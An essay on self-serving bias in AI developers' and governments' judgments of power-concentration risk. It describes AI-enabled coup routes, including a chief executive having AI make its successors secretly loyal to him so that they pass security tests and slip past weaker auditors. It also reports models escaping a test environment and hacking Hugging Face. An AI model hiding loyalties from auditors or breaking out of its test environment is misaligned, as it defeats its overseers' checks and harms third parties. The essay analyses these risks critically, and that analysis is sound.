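# Self-serving bias in how AI developers and governments weigh the risk of concentrated power

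## The three risks and what would count as bias

A small number of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build the most capable AI systems, and governments are deciding how far to supervise them, license them or take over their work. Company and government leaders warn that the technology could do enormous harm. Some of the measures they favour would reduce that harm but also leave fewer people in control of AI, often those who gave the warning. Their judgment may therefore be affected by self-serving bias, a sincere error in the direction that benefits the person judging. An AI developer or government with this bias would underrate the danger of its own power and overrate the dangers that seem to justify it.

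### The risks

Misalignment risk is the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, possibly to the point where humans lose control of it. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to do serious harm, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Power-concentration risk is the risk that control of advanced AI lets a small group escape the checks that others now have on its power.

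A misaligned system does not do what the people who run it want. In misuse and power concentration, the system does what its operator wants, and the harm comes from the operator's aims. A misuser is usually an outsider whom the developer wants to keep out, but a person who concentrates power already has access to the system, often legitimately. Measures that block outsiders therefore do not protect against insiders, and may make them more powerful.

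Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, take power to be an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even against resistance. For the extreme form of concentration they set three conditions: AI must let one actor or a few acquire power, those actors must use it to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The second and third conditions matter, because concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, also has to explain how the influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. (Some surveys use a wider category. The one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, also takes in the unfair distribution of AI's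 benefits.)

### How a small group could seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of the insider's options. In an AI-enabled coup, advanced AI makes it possible for one person or a small group to seize power. Davidson et al. think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that such coups could happen even in established democracies. Their scenarios assume AI that is far more capable than the systems of 2025 and surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

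One route to concentrated power is an AI workforce loyal to its leaders. Even a dictator today needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, and AI systems that replaced them might not refuse. Davidson and his co-authors do not expect these systems to obey slavishly by default, since armies and ministries will examine what they buy. They worry more about pressure from leaders and vague instructions. In one scenario, a military under threat of war buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots then carry out an illegal order.

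Secret loyalties are harder to see. A chief executive with obedient AI systems as his research staff could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, until the armed forces deploy a secretly loyal system that has cleared its security tests. Auditors might catch this, because detection methods will improve too. But the auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the training data and the model's internals.

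The remaining route is exclusive access. If only a few people can use the strongest systems, they can plan, persuade, hack and design weapons at a level nobody else can match. This route is open even if nobody has put AI into the army. The group could build its own weapons quickly and in secret, or an elected leader could use the systems for propaganda and legal manoeuvre to remove the checks on his office one at a time. Exclusive access also makes the other two routes easier, since an executive with far better AI than his auditors can hide a system's loyalties from them.

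None of this depends on alignment failing, because making AI follow human intentions doesn't settle whose intentions it follows. Cotra (2026) likewise argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the situation would be extremely precarious even if misalignment turned out not to be an issue.

### Safety measures that concentrate power

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026), a computer scientist at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, describes the underlying tension as one between control and distribution. He says that fear of misuse and loss of control pushes policy towards restricting access, while fear of concentrated power pushes it towards spreading access and making both companies and governments more transparent. He thinks neither extreme is likely to end well.

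The clearest case is a single national project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the argument for one, which is that absorbing other developers could extend a US project's lead and give it "breathing room". The same passage adds that centralisation may be crucial to the state's monopoly on violence, which is itself an argument about power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a project led by the United States and its allies, concedes that this would take the world "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

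Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes how replacing competing projects with a single one would remove checks on power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental work.) Competitors have the expertise to spot malpractice and a motive to expose it. Competition also pushes developers to sell their best systems, so the rest of society keeps some of the capability. A single project would also be closer to the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Its designers could build in checks and balances, but these would be easier to abandon because they would depend on policy rather than competitive survival.

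Restricted access is a less dramatic and more common risk. A developer that fears its model could help build a bioweapon has a good reason to keep the model from the public. But the restriction seldom applies to the people at the top. Davidson and colleagues expect that chief executives could demand unmonitored use on grounds of productivity, that heads of state could do so on grounds of national security, and that employees would find it hard to stop them. Exclusive access could arise this way without anyone planning a coup. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* acknowledges that giving everyone access is not a simple solution, because distributing powerful systems widely has its own dangers.

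Licensing, in the broad sense of rules that let a government forbid a model, gives a veto to whoever administers them. Anthropic's draft federal bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), is a current example. The Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of over $1 billion in losses, or of more than 50 people being killed or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this concentrates regulatory power in one agency. The objection has some force, but the need for a court order limits the agency.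 The framework behind the bill also covers only the largest developers, so it burdens Anthropic and its biggest rivals rather than newcomers.

Coordinated slowdowns can also concentrate power, because they can freeze the ranking of the companies as well as the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. By November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he was proposing a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Barak compares a pause to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entrenched the states that had tested a bomb before it was signed, and adds that very intrusive verification could concentrate power too. He also mentions a plan by the AI Futures Project that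 calls for complete transparency of research and broad diffusion of AI, so a slowdown need not concentrate power.

It is uncertain how much these measures would add to power-concentration risk, and whether they are worth it. Forethought's note on a single project gives a very uncertain best guess that centralising would be net bad because of power concentration. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. The officials and executives who would run the project will probably help decide whether it is necessary, and they stand to gain or lose power or money from the decision.

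### Telling bias from its look-alikes

Suppose the head of an AI company says that misalignment is the gravest danger and that a careful developer, such as his own company, must therefore stay in front. He may be sincerely biased, meaning that his position has distorted his judgment without his noticing. Or he may be saying what serves him while believing something else, which is strategic misstatement. Critics often mean the latter when they allege regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. Amodei writes that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation has drawn this accusation.

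Selection is another possibility. If the people who most fear misalignment are the ones who join laboratories that promise to deal with it, opinion there will lean that way even if nobody changed their mind after joining. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before Anthropic existed. If so, his stake in Anthropic cannot have created the worry. But this is his own account, and he had already joined the field in 2014. It also concerns only his fear of AI, not how he rates the danger of a powerful Anthropic.

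And the executive may be right. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) complains that every major technological revolution brings the same call for central control in the name of safety and security. That may be true, but an argument that people have often abused can still be sound in a given case. The legal-affairs site Lawfare sensibly says that Amodei has "significant skin in the game", which may alter his analysis, and that policymakers should still listen to him, with some scepticism.

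It matters which explanation holds, because the remedies differ. Penalties for false statements may deter lying but will not correct an honest error. A more varied panel of advisers would offset selection. If the judgment is correct, trying to correct it does harm. The expected evidence also differs. If people are lying, what they say in private will differ from what they say in public. Under selection, people hold their views before they have a stake and keep them afterwards, while under bias their views shift as the stake grows. These causes can also combine, since a laboratory may attract people who trust themselves with power, and holding power may then increase that trust.

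One sign of bias is a gap between an interested party's estimate of a risk and the estimate of disinterested judges who have seen the same evidence. It is hard to give judges the same evidence, because developers know things about their systems that outsiders do not. A gap may therefore reflect the developers' better information, and if so, it should shrink once they share what they know. Disinterested judges are also hard to find, since rival companies have a stake, as do politicians who have campaigned to nationalise the industry.

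A second sign is that the errors follow interest. Ordinary mistakes about an unfamiliar technology should scatter, with some developers overrating the danger they themselves pose and others underrating it. If nearly all of them underrate it, and government officials do the same for government, ignorance is a poor explanation. The most telling cases are those where the interest changes sides, as when an official moves to a company. (Experimenters can go further and assign the stake at random.)

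The third comes from the name-swap test, which is to check whether one would accept the same argument for control if a rival made it. Any leading developer, or the government of any leading country, can argue that "we must get there first, because less careful people are close behind". Someone who accepts this from their own side but rejects it from a competitor should be able to explain why. There may be a good reason, such as that one government answers to courts and voters and the other does not, or that one company has a better safety record. But the difference has to be one that an outsider would recognise. "We know our own intentions" does not qualify, since the rival can say that too. Davidson and colleagues argue similarly that even powerful leaders would want protections against coups if they did not know who would end up able to seize power.

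### An example with invented numbers

A small bias can decide a large question when the options are close. Suppose the choice is between one closely held AI project and several competing ones. In this invented example, a judge with no stake in the outcome puts the chance of a misalignment or misuse catastrophe at 6% with one project and 11% with several. The judge puts the chance that a project's controllers seize power at 10% with one project and 2% with several. If we assume the two risks are equally bad and never overlap, we can add them, and the total is 16% for one project and 13% for several.

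| Estimates used | One project | Several projects | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested judge | 6% + 10% = 16% | 11% + 2% = 13% | Several |
| Controllers put their own abuse at 4% | 6% + 4% = 10% | 11% + 2% = 13% | One |
| Controllers raise the 11% to 16% | 6% + 10% = 16% | 16% + 2% = 18% | One |
| Own abuse at 8%, and the 11% raised to 13% | 6% + 8% = 14% | 13% + 2% = 15% | One |

Either error can flip the choice on its own, if the controllers put the chance that they will abuse their power below 7% or the chance of catastrophe with several projects above 14%. The last row is perhaps the most realistic. Each of its two errors is too small to change the choice alone and could pass for a reasonable difference of opinion, but together they lead the controllers to choose the option that the disinterested judge considers three percentage points more dangerous.

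Exaggerating the danger of AI in general has a weaker effect. If the controllers inflate the catastrophe risk of both options in the same proportion, from 11% to 16% for several projects and from 6% to about 8.7% for one, the total risk is 18% for several projects and 18.7% for one. Several projects still have the lower total risk. Bias matters most when it distorts how the controllers compare their own project with everyone else's.

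Adding the probabilities together assumes that a seizure of power is as bad as a catastrophe. If it is less than five-eighths as bad, the single project has the lower expected harm, even on the disinterested judge's own probabilities. Preferring the single project for that reason would reflect a disagreement about values rather than an error about the odds, but the people who expect to hold the power also have a stake in how bad a seizure is judged to be.

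## The case that those who control AI understate the danger of their own control

Critics give three independent arguments that AI companies underrate the danger of their own power. The first is that established firms profit from rules that newcomers cannot meet. Second, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, observed that the usual ways of reducing AI risk also bring power to the people who use them, so outsiders cannot tell what those people are after. Third, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that an evolved bias would make people sincerely believe they should take power for everyone's good.

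### Rules that only incumbents can meet

The economist George Stigler gave the classic version of the economic argument in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He held that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it mainly benefits them. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now identify the article with the idea.

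Stigler began with the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. An industry can ask the state for money, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products or fixed prices. Money is less attractive because new firms will enter the industry to claim a share of any subsidy, so Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control entry. One of his examples was American aviation, where the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

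Stigler also tested whether the details of a rule follow the interests behind it. By the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which competed with railways mainly over short distances. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways carried freight too far for trucks to compete well, and where the roads were good enough to take the load. These three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Private interests therefore only partly determined the rules, and one of the three factors, the condition of the roads, was a public interest. Texas and Louisiana had a more blatant rule, which allowed a truck serving two or more railway stations to carry only half the load of a truck serving one, although serving an extra station does not make a truck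 any harder on the road.

Members of the Trump administration have turned this kind of argument on the AI companies. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. That October, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, had accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy".

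On 13 September 2026, after Amodei's call to slow development, Sacks extended the charge to OpenAI in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He says Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly on the most capable AI and could slow down without anyone's permission. He accuses them of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they can "form a cartel", and an approval process that would supersede product liability. He says they also want evaluators whose independence he disputes to police competitors who are not even at the frontier. If the two companies don't slow down on their own, he says, he will take their warnings as "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy.

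The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* explains how Anthropic and OpenAI would profit from heavy regulation, which imposes costs that only rich, established firms can easily bear. Regulation could also hold back open models, which anyone can download and run, and which may be the greatest long-term threat to the two companies. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the companies are building a "moat" and using safety as the reason. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* includes his remarks and his view that the calls for caution are meant to please investors before the companies sell shares to the public.

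The argument assumes that the rules cost small firms proportionately more than large ones, that large firms can influence the rules, and that they support them for the sake of that advantage. If so, large firms would be expected to stress dangers that justify burdens on others and say less about dangers that would justify burdens on themselves. Two former insiders describe something like this in the Los Angeles Times. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that the companies promise to set their own auditing terms and choose their evaluators instead of asking for more oversight by that agency. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complains that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI. Developers and governments control that use, so both would benefit if the public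 worried about other dangers.

The companies' proposals fit the argument less well. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the regulations it has supported exempt companies below some level of revenue or training cost, or apply only to the most advanced models, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush start-ups. But an exemption protects a start-up only while it stays small, and Anthropic has most to fear from a competitor that has grown too big for the exemption. Stigler's theory also allows for favours to small firms, which have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest American refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%.

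Sacks's test is also weaker than it looks. He argues that a company which believes its own warnings will slow down, but a company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer, so a sincere company could refuse. The two companies could slow down together, and Sacks tells them to agree not to build superintelligence, but that comes close to the cartel he condemns. He adds that slowing down would be good business anyway, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge liability claims and customers want predictable products. If so, a company could slow down without believing its warnings, and a slowdown wouldn't prove sincerity either. OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, and Sacks could attribute this to self-interest too.

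A rule may be good even if the companies gain from it. In a reassessment summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of drug approval. Requiring proof that a drug is safe and effective may protect patients, even though large firms can bear the cost far better than small innovators. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) warns against concluding that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses, and another ProMarket retrospective lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Kahn points out that although large chains probably find food-safety rules easier to meet, San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. That comparison is less reassuring for frontier AI, where the cost of computing power limits the field to a few companies even without regulation.

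Most versions of the capture charge allege strategic misstatement. Sacks's post repeats the words "stop pretending", and Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, read Sacks's earlier attack as a claim that AI safety is merely a commercial tactic, and disputed that claim. But in March 2026, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological rather than commercial. If he is right, the company is not pretending, and the question is whether its beliefs are accurate. Stigler's theory applies in either case, since an industry can benefit from a rule whatever its leaders believe about it.

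### Power as a by-product of good intentions

Ngo calls the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent AI catastrophes, "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. He does not accuse anyone of pretending. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to control how developers shape the values of AI systems. They also recruit students, prefer to give jobs and grants to people who share their concerns, and try to keep some research and models from the public. Ngo grants that nobody achieves anything without some of this. He thinks this community does more of it than most advocacy groups because it cares so much about results, believes that time is short and nobody else will act, and draws on a narrow elite.

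He wrote about the community rather than the companies because he thinks the public already expects companies to seek power. But the two overlap. Safety advocates helped found three of the leading AI companies, and a company that says it must stay ahead for the sake of safety is using the same reasoning on a larger scale.

If one developer withholds a model because it is dangerous, and another withholds an equally dangerous model to keep an advantage, both can give the same explanation, so an outsider learns almost nothing about their motives. Ngo says that outsiders often respond by ignoring stated motives and judging a proposal by its effect on the balance of power. He considers this strategy useful because people often invent justifications for seeking power after the fact. He therefore expects a backlash against safety measures even when their sponsors mean well, and cites the criticism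 of developers who keep models private and the movement for open-source AI. He also expects the struggle to get harder as more people see what control of AI is worth, because some of them will be extremely good at winning power.

Choices can sometimes reveal motives, though, because the safest option is not always the one that brings the most power. A company that only wanted power would be unlikely to accept a regulator that could overrule it, so whether a company accepts one is evidence about its motives. Ngo's comparison with other advocacy groups is also an impression rather than a measurement, and environmental groups raise money, lobby and recruit students too. As Ngo himself stresses, a group that gains power from its beliefs may still hold accurate beliefs.

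The structural argument therefore does not show whether the people it describes are biased, strategic or right. But Ngo also makes a point about bias. He says that people who think it is their job to *ensure* that AI goes well will be drawn towards controlling others, because anyone they do not control might spoil the plan. Others then resist, which makes the planners more worried and more controlling. Someone in this position could easily exaggerate the danger of other people's freedom without wanting power for its own sake.

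### The conviction that one should be in charge

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that when outsiders cannot read a leader's motives, the leader's own view of them is not much help. He suggests that humans evolved to carry out a certain kind of revolution, in which a young rebel sincerely believes that the rulers are corrupt and that he would do better, and people follow him because he is sincere. Once he has power, he enjoys it and begins to abuse it, as did those of his ancestors who left many descendants. He neither plans nor foresees the abuse.

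Someone with this bias who concludes that he ought to take power has learned little, because he would probably have reached the same conclusion if it were false. Yudkowsky describes such a person as running on "corrupted hardware", whose errors look to him like plain facts about the world. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI company's chief executive has 100 opportunities to take more control, and that taking it would benefit everyone in 10 of them. He feels certain that it would in 9 of those 10 cases, but also in 54 of the other 90. He is then right in only 9 of the 63 cases where he feels certain, or about 14%. If he were wrongly certain in only about 5% of the other 90 cases, he would be right two-thirds of the time when he felt certain, but he could feel exactly as certain as before.

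Yudkowsky's answer is a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when it would benefit the tribe. He writes "would" rather than "seems to" because a biased person will insist that the benefit is real in his case. He justifies the rule by its results, since he thinks people with this bias will get better results by following it than by judging each case. He also thinks that creatures who exaggerated the harm their own gains did to others would need the opposite rule.

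Of the critics' arguments, this one concerns self-serving bias most directly. If it is correct, sincere idealists will often abuse power much as the people they replaced did, and no one will be able to tell from their initial good intentions which of them will do so. It would also explain why the heads of competing AI companies might each honestly conclude that their own company should lead.

The evolutionary story is speculative. Yudkowsky acknowledges elsewhere that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly egalitarian, which gives chiefs less opportunity to profit from their position. But his conclusion requires only that people misjudge in favour of their own power, whatever the cause, and psychologists can test that directly. The rule against cheating covers fewer cases than the bias affects. A company that sells a better product or lobbies openly does not cheat, although its leaders'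 judgment may be just as distorted.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog that published the essay, asked what happens to such rules when the consequences are large, such as when one death would save 500 people. If human extinction were at stake, a chief executive might think he should act even with a 14% chance of being right. But his estimates of the stakes, and of the harm he would do if he were wrong, would come from the same biased judgment.

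### Plans to stop everyone else

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) discusses a plan that resembles the revolutionary's. Its advocates argue that the first team to build safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force, which they call a pivotal act. The team might hack its competitors, destroy their computer chips, turn the public against them or threaten them. Critch had heard the argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were not joking, but he did not think that Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI accepted it.

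Some people argue that the first team to build AGI must destroy other teams' hardware, because AGI could kill everyone and, if the first team lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe system. Critch accepts these premises, except that he would say "the world" rather than "the team" lets the others continue, but he rejects the conclusion. Well before it had AGI, a company could show its systems' surprising abilities to neutral, influential people who had doubted them, and those people could help bring in regulation. Supporters of the argument wrongly assume that the company must do everything itself. Critch does not attribute this mistake to self-interest, but the assumption is convenient for anyone who hopes to run the company.

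His other objections are about strategy, and hold even if the team has judged every risk correctly. Competitors who learn of the plan will fear for their property and perhaps their safety, so they will rush to build a powerful system first and take more risks. A team that recruits people willing to attack the rest of the industry will also find it hard to trust its own members. If the team does obtain a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Critch still wants humanity to have tools that can disable hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AI developers to build them.

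The argument then depends on whether anyone else would act. One commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts expect institutions such as the United Nations not to care, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The record since then is mixed. The Los Angeles Times reports that the US government now tests some companies' models, but that President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax". An AI company may therefore be right to doubt that governments will step in. But it also has an interest in doubting this, because its own claim to act is stronger if outsiders can do less.

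In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed that many states and companies could share the work. Each might install part of a worldwide network of devices that would disable any computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky, who in 2008 had warned against seizing power for the common good, replied in the comments that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had used the phrase "burn all GPUs", meaning the chips that run AI, to be frank about how frightening any effective intervention would be. His questions are fair, because dividing the work among many institutions limits their power only if some of them can refuse or stop the others, and a network that worked as intended might make that difficult.

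### Who may use the strongest hacking models

The problem already arises without a pivotal act. In 2026 the two leading companies built models so good at hacking that they had to decide who could use them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos could find unknown weaknesses in software and exploit them without human help. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave access to its own staff, a small set of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies such as Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase use the model to strengthen digital systems that many others depend on.

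In August, Kahn reports, OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework. OpenAI then announced a broad release in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), with a public version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026). OpenAI's approach therefore gives the public most of the model's benefits, whereas Anthropic withheld its whole model.

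Both restrictions are meant to stop criminals and hostile states from breaking into systems before their owners can repair them. Anthropic argues that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years, while AI is likely to improve substantially within months, so defenders need a head start. Evidence that Mythos is dangerous also comes from outside Anthropic. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks. The cybersecurity team at SACR judged that it "significantly lowers the barrier to entry" for attackers and shortens the time they need to turn a software flaw into a working attack.

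The restrictions leave the most dangerous abilities with employees of the two companies and the customers, partners and testers they select. Small firms, foreign governments and independent researchers have to rely on the companies' judgment about who deserves early protection. Governments can narrow access further, as the Trump administration did in June when it briefly restricted foreign access to Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Partly in response, Kahn notes, the British government began to assess what it would lose if shut out of the best American systems.

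The economic argument explains only part of this. A company that holds back its best product gives up sales, at least for a while, which would be an unusual way to exploit a monopoly. But its reputation for caution may attract investors, as Rolfes suggests, and its partners get better protection than their smaller competitors. One test will be whether Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep equally capable open models off the market after defenders have had their head start. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks.

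Ngo's point applies more directly, since withholding models is one of his examples, and a cautious company and a power-hungry one would both have withheld Mythos. If Yudkowsky is right, the executives' confidence in their own restraint is poor evidence that they can be trusted with the model. Critch's objections have less force here, because neither company is attacking its competitors. Glasswing resembles what he recommends, because Anthropic is showing outsiders what its system can do and letting them act on it. But he had neutral outsiders in mind, and Anthropic chose its own partners.

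Sacks, quoted by Kahn, says that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks himself thinks it is too powerful to centralise. Both fears are reasonable for a model that can hack. Unrestricted release would arm attackers immediately, so the critics have a better case against how the companies choose who gets access than against restricting access at all. In reply to the general charge about concentrated power, Amodei says that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing power, but that this is very different from saying that only one or a few companies will survive. He adds that open models are only a partial answer, since they need computing power too. OpenAI says it will widen access to Astra's cyber abilities through a programme called Daybreak.

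These replies concern the people the companies shut out. They do not address what a chief executive or a trusted employee might do with unfiltered access, which is the danger Davidson and colleagues describe. The controls OpenAI announced in August also focus on other risks, with closer monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions and test environments from which a model cannot easily reach the internet. OpenAI had good reason to start there, because its models had just escaped from a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. But self-serving bias could produce the same priorities. A company that worried as much about its own people would also record and limit what its executives can ask of the unfiltered model, publish its criteria for granting access, and say when the exclusive period will end.

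## The case that the warnings are sincere, and what sincerity proves

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the charge that the warnings are strategic is plainly false. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) responds to three versions of it: that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the product is, that it distracts people from the harm AI already does, and that it helps bring about regulatory capture. Alexander replies that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". These arguments concern whether the leaders believe what they say about AI, but people can believe all of it and still misjudge what they themselves would do with power.

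### Experts outside the companies

Alexander's main evidence is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. The group ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

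The team asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more. Alexander was therefore right to say "over half", and right that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

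Nine in ten of the people invited did not answer, though, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Self-selection can make a large difference. When *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of an event at Harvard, the mean answer was 50.5%, against 16.2% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, although wording and answer format also differed. If researchers who would say 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as the rest, about 26% of all those invited would hold that view, instead of 51%. That would still be thousands of researchers, most of whom have nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's share price.

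The survey is weaker support for the claim that outsiders are *just as* worried as insiders, because it includes few insiders. Portfolio notes that the leading companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* offers a closer comparison. It reports on a survey that asked researchers an open question about what worries them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and the share was about the same in universities and in industry. So Alexander is right that company staff don't stand out, at least if industry in general is a fair guide to Anthropic and OpenAI. But most researchers evidently worry more about other things, even if they would put the chance of extinction at 10% when asked.

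Some of researchers' other concerns about AI involve power. In the AI Impacts survey, roughly 70% of respondents found it a substantial or extreme concern that authoritarian rulers might use AI to control their populations, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers to name the main danger of the next ten years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% chose malicious use and 28.2% chose structural effects, which included the concentration of power in a few companies. Fewer chose misalignment. The Cybernews sample is small, and the AI Impacts question was about authoritarian rulers, not AI companies. Still, a company leader who treats misalignment as the overriding danger has less support among researchers elsewhere than one who calls it serious.

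Alexander also names people who gave something up to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award for his part in inventing deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit. He now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

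These departures are strong evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence of independence, because most of these people formed or developed their views inside the companies. Alexander says that Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, but that was true only after he had left one. Independence may soon become even harder to judge. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects employees who become rich when their companies go public to spend some of the proceeds on AI safety advocacy. Anthropic shares could then fund the salary of a non-profit expert who never worked at the company.

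### Warnings older than the companies

On 27 October 2013, Amodei discussed with Yudkowsky and others how to keep superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. The transcript runs to 62 pages. He did not work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. The transcript is better evidence of his sincerity than his own recollection that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, because it is a record from the period and predates his entry into the field.

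Amodei supported coordination between AI companies, which Sacks may call a cartel, years before he had a company to protect. Alexander notes that in a 2017 podcast Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, said he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that the labs form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. By Hedley's account, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

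*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an early blog post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was fairly likely that an advanced AI would be indifferent to people and wipe them out while pursuing some other goal.

This evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leaders invented their fear of AI to sell something. But it does not rule out a selection effect, since the people who founded safety-minded laboratories may have been the ones who already feared AI.

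Selection may also have favored people who trusted themselves, a trait the old documents do not record. Yudkowsky and Amodei both feared superintelligence in 2013. Yudkowsky later argued that nobody should build it with present methods, while Amodei started a company that tries to build powerful AI safely. Among equally fearful people, those who started companies presumably had more confidence in their own care and good intentions. An industry founded this way would have leaders who sincerely worried about AI but had unusually few worries about themselves. A more telling record would show how much power each leader thought the head of any AI laboratory should have, both before and after becoming one.

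### Whether a plot would look like this

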